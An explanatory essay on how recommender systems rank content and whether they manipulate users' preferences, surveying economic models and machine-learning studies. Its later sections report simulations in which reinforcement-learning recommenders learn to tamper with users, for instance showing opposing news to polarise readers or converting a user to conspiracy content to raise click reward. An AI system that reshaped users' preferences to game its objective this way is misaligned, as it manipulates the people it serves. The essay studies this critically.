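# Preference manipulation by recommender systems, and whether users' meta-preferences can identify it

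## What recommender systems do and what a preference is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (videos, posts, songs, products) for each user of a service. Such systems produce YouTube's home page, the feeds of Instagram and X, and Amazon's product suggestions. Billions of people scroll through recommendations every day, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

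Recommender systems choose what to show people based on their past behaviour. What people see can change what they like, so a system that adapts to its users' preferences may also be changing those preferences over months. Preference manipulation is the objectionable kind of change. Researchers disagree about how to recognise it, and one proposal is that only *meta-preferences*, people's preferences about their own preferences, can distinguish it from a change the user would welcome.

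### From millions of items to one screen

Platforms keep much of the detail secret, but the general design is public. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a four-stage pipeline, drawing on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

The first stage is moderation, in which automatic filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower place later. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. This step has to use little compute, so it often runs on a smaller and cruder version of the ranking model. The ranking stage gives each candidate a score and sorts the candidates by it. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole. Five videos about the same scandal may each score well but be dull together, which is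 why Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from one author. The user sees the items at the top of the final list, and engineers call these items a *slate*.

Real systems are more complicated than that. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a post through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. In that code, the "For You" timeline starts with about 1,700 candidate posts and filters them both before and after ranking. It removes posts older than 48 hours before any model scores them. The spam and gore filters run after scoring, if X has switched them on.

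### How a post gets its score

The ranking formula is where a platform puts a price on each thing a user might do. Thorburn and colleagues call it a *value model*. It is mostly a weighted sum of predicted *engagement*, meaning measurable activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and purchases. Machine-learning models estimate how probable each response is, largely from how similar users responded to similar posts. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on algorithmic filtering, quotes a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues:

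Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and dwell time is how long the user lingers on it. The last three terms estimate whether the item belongs to a category the platform wants to limit, rather than how the user will respond. The weights are illustrative.

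Take two invented posts, a recipe for lentil soup and a clip about an unsolved murder, and suppose the models make these predictions for one viewer, with dwell time in minutes:

| Term | Weight | Soup: prediction | Soup: points | Clip: prediction | Clip: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Share | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
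| Dwell time | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −3.00 |
| **Total** | | | **2.30** | | **0.97** |

The soup ranks first only because of the clickbait penalty. On the engagement terms alone, the clip scores 4.44 and the soup 2.56, mostly because the viewer would spend longer on the clip. If the clip's maker wrote a less sensational title and the estimated probability of clickbait fell from 0.30 to 0.10, the clip's score would rise to 2.97 and it would rank first, although the viewer would still be only half as likely to press "like" on it as on the soup.

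Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, their study of X, that in any weighted sum, enough of one predicted response can always make up for a lack of another, at a rate fixed by the weights. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published such a formula before. X has since changed the weight for replies, which was 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

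Code without the weights reveals much less. The 2025 release that Bekavac and Mayer audited contains 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, because X keeps the working values elsewhere. A reader of that code can see which user responses the system predicts, but not which of them raise a post's ranking.

Platforms can choose weights in several ways, according to Thorburn and colleagues. A weight can be negative, as for a click on "See Fewer Posts Like This", and it can differ from user to user. It may also need adjusting when the screen changes. If a platform makes the "like" button bigger, more people will press it, so each press becomes a weaker sign that they valued the post.

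### The next response or the next six months

A recommender is *myopic* if it is trained to maximize only the next response, and *long-horizon* if it is trained to maximize the total over many steps. Suppose one video would keep a viewer watching for ten minutes tonight but put her off the app for a week, while another would keep her watching for six minutes tonight and on each of the next six evenings. A myopic system would show her the first video, while a system with a one-week horizon would show her the second because it yields 42 minutes over the week.

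Long-horizon systems typically use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. The reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, so the program can learn to accept less reward now for more later.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write that recommender systems have traditionally been myopic but that long-horizon systems are a growing trend, with notable work by YouTube and Meta, among others. It is hard to tell from outside how far a particular feed has adopted long horizons. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, quotes Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, on a new model for Instagram's short videos that ranks whole sequences of them instead of evaluating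 each one independently. Li credited a set of changes, including this one, with raising the time people spent on those videos by over 4% in the third quarter of 2026. But a sequence may cover only a single sitting, and the announcement does not show that Instagram trains on a horizon of weeks.

The two designs also overlap somewhat, because a formula based only on the next response can still serve a long-run goal. Some platforms keep the ordinary weighted sum but use an algorithm to choose the weights, to increase one overriding measure such as retention (whether users come back). Moehring and colleagues report that retention is one of TikTok's two key metrics, along with time spent.

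### What counts as a preference

A *preference* is a person's liking or disliking of one thing relative to others. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) draw on a distinction from psychology between a desire, which has a single object, and a preference, which ranks alternatives. For example, someone can want both soup and cake but prefer the cake.

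A preference concerns how someone would like the world to be, whereas a belief describes how it is and can be false. For example, a viewer might avoid crime documentaries because she dislikes gore and believes they are all gory. If she sees a good one without gore, she may start watching them even though her distaste for gore hasn't changed.

Moods and habits can also look like preferences. After a bad day at work, a person may want to watch nothing more demanding than dog videos, but the mood has passed by the weekend. A habit can outlast the liking that started it, so that someone opens an app every morning without knowing why. Feeds may affect several of these at once. Carroll and colleagues cite separate studies of effects on behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences.

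Franklin and colleagues argue for a wider definition, which covers any process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. This definition counts emotional reactions and habits as preferences. It has some merit, since much scrolling is automatic. But it makes it harder to ask whether a feed changed someone's tastes or only their habits, which the narrower definition keeps separate. That difference may matter a lot for the question of manipulation.

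### What people do and what they say

Nobody can observe a preference directly. Economists often infer it from people's choices and call the result a *revealed preference*. They can also ask people what they prefer, and the answer is a *stated preference*. Recommenders rely heavily on revealed preferences.

The same behaviour can have many explanations. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and then stops at another for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy videos of the second kind and want more. Or the second video may merely have been eye-catching, and the user may have no preference between the two kinds, prefer the first, or think both are a waste of time and want something else. The user may also have been hate-watching, or not watching at all because their spouse had started talking. A system that has only the twelve seconds to go on cannot distinguish these cases, and is likely to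 respond to all of them with more videos of the second kind.

More observations do not remove the difficulty. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that, without some normative assumptions, observation cannot establish both what a person prefers and how rationally that person acts. Twelve seconds of viewing, for example, could come from a sensible viewer who likes the video or an impulsive one who doesn't.

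Asking people has its own weakness. They may not answer honestly, and the wording of the question can sway them. Franklin and colleagues add that the industry has largely moved away from systems that use people's ratings, on the grounds that ratings predict behaviour less well. (This is a slightly odd reason to drop them, if the worry is that behaviour misleads in the first place.)

The two kinds of evidence can conflict. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules. Meta's research suggested that people engage with such posts more on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

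### Nadia's feed

To calculate with preferences, software needs them as numbers. A common model represents the user and the item as vectors, which are simply lists of numbers of the same length. Carroll and colleagues write *u*ₜ for a user's preferences at time *t* and *x*ₜ for the item the user picks. The value that the user gets from the item is then the product of the two:

value = *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ = *u*₁*x*₁ + *u*₂*x*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*x*ₙ

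In words: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results.

Nadia, an invented user, joins a video service because she likes cooking videos. Her vector has two entries, one for cooking and one for true crime, and starts at (0.9, 0.2). A pure cooking video is (1, 0), so its predicted value to her is 0.9. A pure crime video is (0, 1) and gets 0.2. A film about a poisoned wedding cake is (0.5, 0.5) and gets 0.55. Real systems use far more entries, and those entries need not correspond to anything with a name.

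Six months later Nadia watches mostly true crime. The service now estimates her vector as (0.3, 0.8), so the crime video scores 0.8, the cooking video scores 0.3, and the poisoned cake video still scores 0.55. Any such change in her inferred preferences is a *preference shift*, whatever caused it and whether or not it benefited her. The cause can't be determined from the vectors alone. The service can't observe Nadia's tastes directly, so it infers them from what she picked from the slates it showed her.

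Several explanations fit that record. Nadia may have discovered something she would always have liked, having never been shown a well-made crime documentary before. Her tastes may have changed, so that the slow bread-making videos she used to watch to the end now bore her. Or the feed may have offered her little else. If it showed her eighteen crime videos and two stale recipes every evening, she would watch a fair amount of crime even if her tastes had not changed at all. More than one of these explanations may be true at once, and telling them apart from clicks is a separate statistical problem.

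We need to ask whether the system changed Nadia's tastes during her six months on the service and, if it did, whether that was manipulation. Even if the system did change them, she may have nothing to complain about. Friends change each other's tastes all the time, and few people who came to love opera through a friend feel wronged by it.

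## Why a profit-seeking platform would gain by shaping tastes

A friend who takes someone to the opera doesn't usually earn a commission on the tickets. A platform does earn money from what its users watch and buy, so it may have a reason to change what they like even if the change does nothing for them. The usual economic argument has four premises:

1. The platform's revenue depends on what users choose.
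2. Users' choices respond to what the platform shows them, and it can show each of them something different.
3. The platform knows more than users do about what will attract them.
4. Users neither correct for this nor leave.

If all four premises are true, the platform can make money by leading people to choices they would reject if they knew what it knows. Showing that it can also make money by shaping their tastes takes a further step. Even before that step, each premise faces an objection.

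### Objections to the premises

Under most business models, a platform's revenue depends on what its users choose. Advertisers pay for views, sellers pay commissions, and subscribers cancel if they find nothing to watch. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) list fifteen objectives other than independent advice that might guide a platform's recommendations. These include sponsored placement, retention, and shaping how users perceive what they see.

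Good recommendations are profitable too. In a model by Ng (2025), a platform that accurately recommends products by value for money earns less on each sale, because sellers have to cut their prices, but more people buy, so even a monopolist prefers accurate recommendations. Drugov and Jeon (2026), in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, find that a platform funded by subscriptions has a reason to raise the benefit users expect from it, but also a reason to favour its own shows, which strengthens its position in later negotiations with outside suppliers. So the first premise gives a platform a motive to influence choices, but the direction of that influence depends on the details of the business.

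Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, cites a 2016 study which found that recommendations accounted for 80% of about 160 million hours of video streamed on Netflix. This could mean that Netflix has great influence over its viewers, or just that it is good at guessing what they want. Telling these apart takes experiments on real users. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, point out that an unfiltered list of everything would be a poor standard of comparison, because selecting and ordering are part of the service.

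The third premise can hold without a platform having deep knowledge of anyone. A platform that has watched ten thousand similar people start a game can predict that the game will seem exciting for a week, without understanding why this particular player likes it. The premise would sound implausible if it meant that a platform knows people better than they know themselves, since Haupt's own subject is how badly platforms measure preferences. In the extreme case where the measurements are pure noise, a system designed to please everyone will show everyone whatever the majority likes. If a tenth of users love opera, they will never see any.

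The fourth premise has some experimental support. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, first recorded people's preferences and then had them make choices with the help of personalised recommendations. Participants noticed the difference in quality between two algorithms but greatly underestimated it. When the estimated gain from the better algorithm rose by $1, the amount they would pay for it rose by only $0.15 on average.

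The standard objection is that competition and reputation will correct this, since a platform that misleads people should lose them to one that doesn't. In Ng's model, competing platforms recommend more accurately than a monopolist, though accuracy falls again when consumers search across several platforms. But *Recommendation Power and Competition* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) describes conditions under which two competing firms both bias their recommendations, although the bias would disappear if their products differed more.

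Reputation may work better if software keeps the records. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes a market in which an AI agent compares offers from several platforms for the user and records whether each platform's earlier claims were accurate. In one case, the agent discounted the overconfident wording of a platform with a mixed history and ranked its item second. But when platforms stock similar goods, they compete more on how they describe the same item, so the agent's judgement of those descriptions matters more. Most people scrolling through a feed have no such agent.

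### How glossiness works

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) builds a mathematical model on premises much like these. It assumes the fourth and works out when a platform's extra knowledge helps users and when it hurts them.

A platform has *n* products. At each moment it offers the user one of them at a price *p*. Each product has a quality θ, which is 1 if the product is good and 0 if it is bad, and the user's benefit from buying it is θ − *p*. She doesn't know θ and learns about it slowly, by using the product. Only bad products produce bad news, normally at a rate γ, so after a single piece of bad news she knows the product is bad.

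Some bad products are *glossy*, meaning they have an attractive surface or hidden costs and produce no bad news while the gloss lasts. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games such as *Candy Crush*, which attract players with sophisticated graphics, often let them succeed early, and then earn money from in-game purchases. Social media platforms don't charge users, but catchy content early on can raise engagement and therefore what advertisers pay.

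The user's belief that a product is good is a probability, μ. As long as no bad news arrives, it rises:

dμ/dt = μ(1 − μ)(1 − λ)γ

Here λ is the probability that a bad product is still glossy. Belief rises fastest when the user is unsure (μ near one half) and when she would normally discover a bad product quickly (γ large). It rises slowly when gloss is likely (λ large), because she then learns less from the lack of bad news. She knows gloss exists and allows for it correctly.

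The platform always charges μ, because the buyer would refuse a higher price and a lower one would bring in less money. The price therefore rises the longer a product goes without bad news.

Without data on other users, the platform knows no more than she does, so it offers the product she rates highest until bad news arrives, then the next highest, and so on. With the data, it can tell which products are glossy for people like her. She doesn't realise this, so she infers nothing from which product the platform offers her. Her failure to realise it is the model's only departure from full rationality, and the harm depends on it. If she did realise it, she could treat any offer other than her own favourite as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could no longer use what it knows.

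When the platform knows that a product is glossy, it has one reason to avoid the product and another to offer it. The product is bad, so bad news will eventually come and end the sales. Until then, though, the user's belief in the product will rise without interruption, and the price will rise with it. The platform does better to sell her the product if the gloss lasts, and to steer her away from it if the gloss wears off quickly.

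### Two language courses

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a website sells language courses by the month to a learner who will stay for six months. A good course is worth $100 a month to her, and a bad one is worth nothing. A tenth of bad courses look appealing at first. Any other bad course has a 50% chance each month of being recognized as bad.

The site has two courses. The flashy one is glossy, with lively videos and easy early lessons, and is therefore bad. The plain one is not glossy and may be good or bad.

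Suppose first that gloss lasts the full six months, and that the learner initially gives the plain course a 52% chance of being good and the flashy course 50%. A site without data would offer the plain course at $52, while a site with data offers the flashy one at $50. After a month without bad news about the flashy course, she reasons that a good course would certainly have produced none, and that a bad one would have produced none with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Her belief that the course is good rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55), or about 0.65, and the price rises to $65. By the sixth month she is paying $89 for a worthless course.

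Now suppose that gloss disappears within the first month, before it can hide anything, and that she starts out slightly preferring the flashy course, at 52% to 50%. In either case, if bad news arrives about one course, the site moves her to the other. The averages over six months are:

| Gloss lasts | Site has data? | Offered first | She pays | Worth to her | Her net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
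| Six months | No | Plain | $432 | $328 | −$104 |
| Six months | Yes | Flashy | $448 | $0 | −$448 |
| Under a month | No | Flashy | $333 | $212 | −$121 |
| Under a month | Yes | Plain | $362 | $316 | −$46 |

She loses money in every row because one of the two courses is bad and she can't tell which. Across all the courses she might meet, her estimates would be right on average, and she would break even without the data. When gloss is brief, the site earns $29 more with the data and she loses $75 less, so both are better off. When gloss lasts, the site earns only $16 more with the data, and she loses $344 more. A platform may therefore do a lot of damage for a fairly small gain.

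A larger catalogue can make this worse. If half of all courses are bad and a tenth of the bad ones are glossy, each course has a 5% chance of being glossy. The chance that at least one is glossy is about 10% with two courses, 64% with twenty and 99% with a hundred, and the site needs only one. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products reduces users' welfare if gloss lasts long enough, users initially rate the products about equally, and there are already enough products, whereas ordinary choice theory treats extra options as good for the consumer.

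The theorems show that manipulation can be profitable, but not how often it happens. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the same economists left competition between platforms to future work and called for research to measure the problem. They were also unsure whether the problem would last once users got used to platforms with so much data.

### When demand itself moves

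Nobody's tastes change in the glossiness model. The learner always wants a good course, but she is wrong about whether she has one. If someone told her the truth in the fifth month, she would stop paying. A real change of taste would be harder to undo, because she could know everything about the course and still want it.

In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) study what happens if persuasion can directly raise what people are willing to pay. In their main example, one seller faces buyers whose valuations of a product are spread evenly, say from $0 to $100. Without advertising, the most profitable price is $50, and half of the buyers purchase the product. If advertising must raise everyone's valuation by the same amount, the price rises to about $57.

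Targeted advertising is more powerful. If the seller can raise each person's valuation by a different amount, at a cost that grows with the square of the increase, its best price is about $82. It raises every valuation between about $18 and $82 to exactly $82, and spends nothing on people who would already pay that much. As a result, 82% of people buy at a price that only 18% would have paid before.

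Dai and Koh calculate welfare in two ways for a buyer who originally valued a product at $60 and now pays $82 for it. By her original valuation, she has lost $22, and the advertising manipulated her into a bad purchase. By her new valuation, she has broken even, and the advertising looks more like a complement that makes the product more enjoyable to own. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treated advertising this way in work that Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* describes. Dai and Koh's model gives no reason to prefer either figure. The same difficulty arises for any change of taste, since a person may judge the change differently before and after it happens.

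Moving demand doesn't have to hurt buyers, even by their original valuations. A designer who wanted to help them could make a low price profitable by raising a few low valuations just enough to meet it. In the same example, this lowers the price to about $27. The seller then has to sell to more than nine in ten people to match its earlier profit, so some buyers pay more than they originally thought the product was worth, while the others get it cheaply. A profit-seeking seller has no reason to choose this plan.

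Dai and Koh deliberately leave open how advertising raises valuations. It could give people a new taste or a false belief. Their model shows why a firm would pay to shift demand, but the result would be the same if advertising gave every buyer a false belief and changed no one's tastes.

### Steering, persuasion and recommendation power

A platform may be able to profit without changing users' beliefs or tastes. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) distinguishes *steering* from *persuasion*. An online shoe shop, for example, might earn a commission on a new pair of shoes but not on a familiar pair. If it lists the new pair first, some shoppers will buy it because they don't have time to look further. This is steering, and it works even if shoppers learn nothing from the order. Persuasion occurs when a shopper who knows how the algorithm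 chooses the order infers from it which pair is more likely to suit her.

When the algorithm is opaque, the platform does best by always putting the profitable pair first. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest transparency as a possible remedy for manipulation, but Boleslavsky and colleagues find that its effect depends on what the shopper already thinks of the new pair. If she has moderate hopes for it, a transparent platform will make first place a good sign, and she benefits. If her hopes are low, the platform will make first place a *bad* sign, to encourage her to keep looking. Shoppers without the time to keep looking are then left with the pair that probably suits them worse.

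Franck and Peitz use the term *recommendation power* for a related kind of control. A platform has it if it decides what users notice and if sellers also depend on it to reach those users. Their later article gives a simple scoring rule:

score = *v* − α*p*

where *v* is the estimated value of an item to the user, *p* is its price, and α is a number that the platform picks. Suppose one pair of headphones is worth $60 to someone and costs $40, while another is worth $45 and costs $15. With α = 0 the platform ranks by value alone, and the first pair wins by 60 to 45. With α = 1 it ranks by what the user gains after paying, and the second pair wins by 30 to 20. Her tastes are the same in both cases, and she would have difficulty telling from the screen which rule the platform had used.

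Reordering a list is easier than changing a person's tastes, which weakens the argument that platforms will set out to shape tastes. But the concern remains, since steering or the way an algorithm learns may still shift tastes without anyone at the company having planned it.

### An older dispute about created wants

Long before recommender systems existed, economists argued about whether businesses create the wants they satisfy. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that they do, and that this undermines the case for producing more goods. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. If the man can't help having these passions, we should applaud efforts to supply the goods. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them up further, he might do better with fewer demons.

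Galbraith thought that production creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising. He took the success of advertising as evidence that the wants it creates are not very urgent, because a hungry man doesn't have to be told that he needs food.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted that people learn most of their wants from others and that hardly any beyond food, shelter and sex are innate. But he argued that this doesn't make learned wants unimportant. His own taste for Jane Austen's novels was not innate, and schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature. If a want mattered little whenever the producer who satisfied it had also helped create it, literature and music would be nearly worthless.

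This seems to be a good reply to anyone who objects to a feed merely because it changed someone's tastes. Hayek's other point applies less well to recommenders. He argued that no single producer can determine what people want, because each competes with all the others and with the example of friends and neighbours. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could do this deliberately. A recommender is in a stronger position than the advertisers Hayek had in mind, because it decides which competing offers a person sees, though it is still far from the only influence on anyone.

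Competition also limits what a platform can earn from a new taste. If Nadia's video service teaches her to love true crime, she becomes a better customer for every service that carries it. Her service would gain more by giving her a taste for something only it supplies, such as its own series.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, both broadly defined. For example, someone who listens to a lot of good music tends to want more of it. On their account, this is because she has built up a skill in appreciating music, which they call *consumption capital*, and not because her taste has changed. An hour of listening now gives her more of the appreciation she always wanted, which in effect lowers its price.

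They treated advertising in a similar way. A household buys a product to get something else, such as social prestige. If *g* is the amount of prestige the household thinks it gets from one unit of a product, and *p* is the product's price, then the perceived cost of a unit of prestige is *p*/*g*. Suppose a scarf costs $50 and an advertisement raises *g* from 1 to 1.25. The perceived cost falls from $50 to $40, and sales rise with no change in taste. Stigler and Becker say that the household may be right or wrong about *g*. If it is wrong, it is in much the same position as the learner with the flashy course.

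They say the thesis that tastes are stable can't be directly proved, and they defend it on the grounds that it leads to better explanations than the alternative. This doesn't show that Nadia's tastes stayed the same during her six months on the service, but it does offer another description of what may have happened, in which she got better at following crime documentaries and so enjoys them more. The service could profit from that just as easily as from a change in her tastes.

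## How a recommendation algorithm can shift preferences without anyone intending it

Nadia's video service could gain from a change in her tastes even if nobody who works there wants one. Suppose the engineers set its recommender to maximise only the minutes she watches over six months. How much she watches in June depends on what she likes in June, which depends partly on what the recommender showed her in May. A learning algorithm that tries many sequences of videos and repeats the ones that led to more minutes will therefore favour sequences that change her tastes in ways that keep her watching. The only data it needs about her is how many minutes she watches after each sequence.

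Some tastes keep people watching because they are easier to satisfy. If a service has forty good videos about bread and four thousand good crime documentaries, someone who likes bread videos will run out within weeks, while someone who likes crime documentaries could keep watching for years.

Other tastes raise the score because they are easier to predict. Suppose the recommender shows one video an evening. One viewer wants cooking on half her evenings and crime on the other half, in no discernible pattern, so the recommender picks the right video half the time. Another viewer wants crime on nine evenings out of ten, so the recommender is right 90% of the time if it always shows her crime. Both enjoy the right video equally, but the second viewer clicks almost twice as often.

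An objective like this creates an *influence incentive*, meaning that the best way to score well on it involves changing the user. Whether the incentive exists depends on what the objective measures and how people respond to what they see, not on what the company intends.

### Early warnings and what the simulations did

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks would learn to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", instead of learning to show people what they like to click on.

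Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, quote this remark and restate the idea in statistical terms. A prediction error is

*e* = *y* − *ŷ*

where *y* is what the user does and *ŷ* is what the platform predicted. Statisticians normally treat *y* as fixed and try to improve *ŷ*. A platform can also shrink the error by moving *y* towards *ŷ*. In their most extreme example, the maker of a stress-reduction app wants to know which users are at high risk, and the platform supplying the predictions makes them accurate by turning high predicted risk into high actual risk. They offer no evidence that any platform has done this.

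Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For a recommender, the inputs are its users. Individual users may change their interests, or the mix of people using the service may change. If the average reader of a news site becomes more extreme, for example, readers may have changed their minds or moderates may have left.

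They also pointed out that an incentive can be present but *hidden*. A myopic system is rewarded only for the next response, so it normally behaves as if it had nothing to gain from changing anyone. To test how reliable this is, they built a small game in which cooperating lowers an agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that maximizes only its current-round score should never cooperate.

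Simple myopic learners almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop, which ran many copies of the learner in parallel and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward was unchanged. One likely reason is that the outer loop compares the copies' performance over a longer period, by which time the gains from cooperating exceed the reward they gave up early on.

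The same thing happened in a toy news recommender. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift occurred only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time. Among less accurate learners, the outer loop was associated with less drift. The simulation doesn't test whether news articles change real readers, because the researchers programmed every top article to raise interest in its topic. But it suggests that engineers could increase the drift by changing only the training procedure. This may matter for platforms that keep a myopic formula and use an algorithm to choose its weights to raise retention, since that procedure is also an outer loop.

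Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, credit Russell with the basic worry and try to make it precise. Their causal diagram has arrows from a recommendation to the user's opinions, from those opinions to later clicks, and from the clicks to the reward. A system can learn *user tampering* if it can raise its expected reward through this path. It *exploits* tampering if the same training would have produced a different rule for choosing recommendations had recommendations not affected users' opinions.

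Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation has five users and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. Each user has a probability of clicking on an article from each source. The strongly left-wing user starts at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. Showing users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research into polarisation on social media, though they acknowledge that it is a great simplification.

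The recommender gets one point per click and makes 30 recommendations. A quick calculation shows what it stands to gain. If it always showed the strongly left-wing user left-wing articles, it could expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Now suppose that eight right-wing articles are enough to raise her probability to the maximum. Those eight would earn only 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 recommendations would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3. (The number eight is invented.)

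The trained system found a strategy of this kind. In the first quarter of the session, it mostly tested what the user responded to. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles and right-wing users left-wing ones, despite getting few clicks. In the second half, it showed users articles from their own side. It didn't use this strategy on centrist users, since nothing it did could polarise them. The strategy also carried over to users who hadn't appeared in training.

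A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, received about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that safer policies with similar rewards exist, but that training repeatedly converged on the unsafe one. The random phase would include a few polarising articles, which somewhat weakens their conclusion. Still, it is a little worrying that the algorithm settled on such a deliberate-looking strategy for so little extra reward.

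### A decision problem in which the user can change

Each of these simulations built in one particular kind of influence. A more general description starts from the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning task. It has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each move. The reward function is assumed never to change, which is reasonable for chess but less so for people, because their preferences can change.

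Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They define a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* as

*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*θ⟩

- *S* is the set of states of the outside world, such as which videos are available.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the user could be in, and θ is one of them.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
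- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) is the probability of each next state of the world and of the user, given the current ones and the action.
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that a user in cognitive state θ gives to taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in *s*′.

*T* covers the user as well as the world, so an action can change the person who will score the next one. The cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how someone evaluates an action, such as beliefs and moods. A change in θ may therefore be a change of taste, ordinary learning or a bad mood.

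With several possible scores for the same action, someone has to decide which ones count. A recommender trained on engagement makes this decision by default. Each click comes from the user as she is at that moment, so over a horizon of *H* steps the system maximises

*R*θ₀(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + *R*θ₁(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + … + *R*θ_H₋₁(*s*_H₋₁, *a*_H₋₁, *s*_H)

Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward*, one of eight objectives they compare. It rewards the system for changing the user's preferences so that she gives higher scores, even though it sounds respectful because it always defers to the preferences she has at the time.

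### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Their main example is a man called Bob, who starts out wanting nothing to do with conspiracy theories. At each step the system can either show him conspiracy content, which puts him in an "influenced" state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows:

| Bob's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
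|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The first push is very unwelcome and scores −100. By the next step Bob is a conspiracy theorist, so every later push scores +100. The totals are:

| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always push |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 × 10 = 30 | −100 + 2 × 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |

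The system scores higher by leaving Bob alone if there are two steps, and by converting him if there are three or more. Each step beyond the third adds 90 points to the advantage of converting him. The original Bob would have hated this outcome, but his preferences determine the score only for the first step.

One could object that −100 is too small a penalty. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, ten days as one should seem worse to him than two, so his first score should fall as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his new way of life, the original Bob could lower his again, and so on without end. The underlying problem is that adding up the scores treats a point from one Bob as worth the same as a point from the other, and it isn't clear what justifies that.

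In a real feed, the first push may carry a much smaller penalty than in the example, because a recommender that counts clicks would record Bob's disgust as one skipped video. But he might delete the app, and the platform would then lose any future revenue from him.

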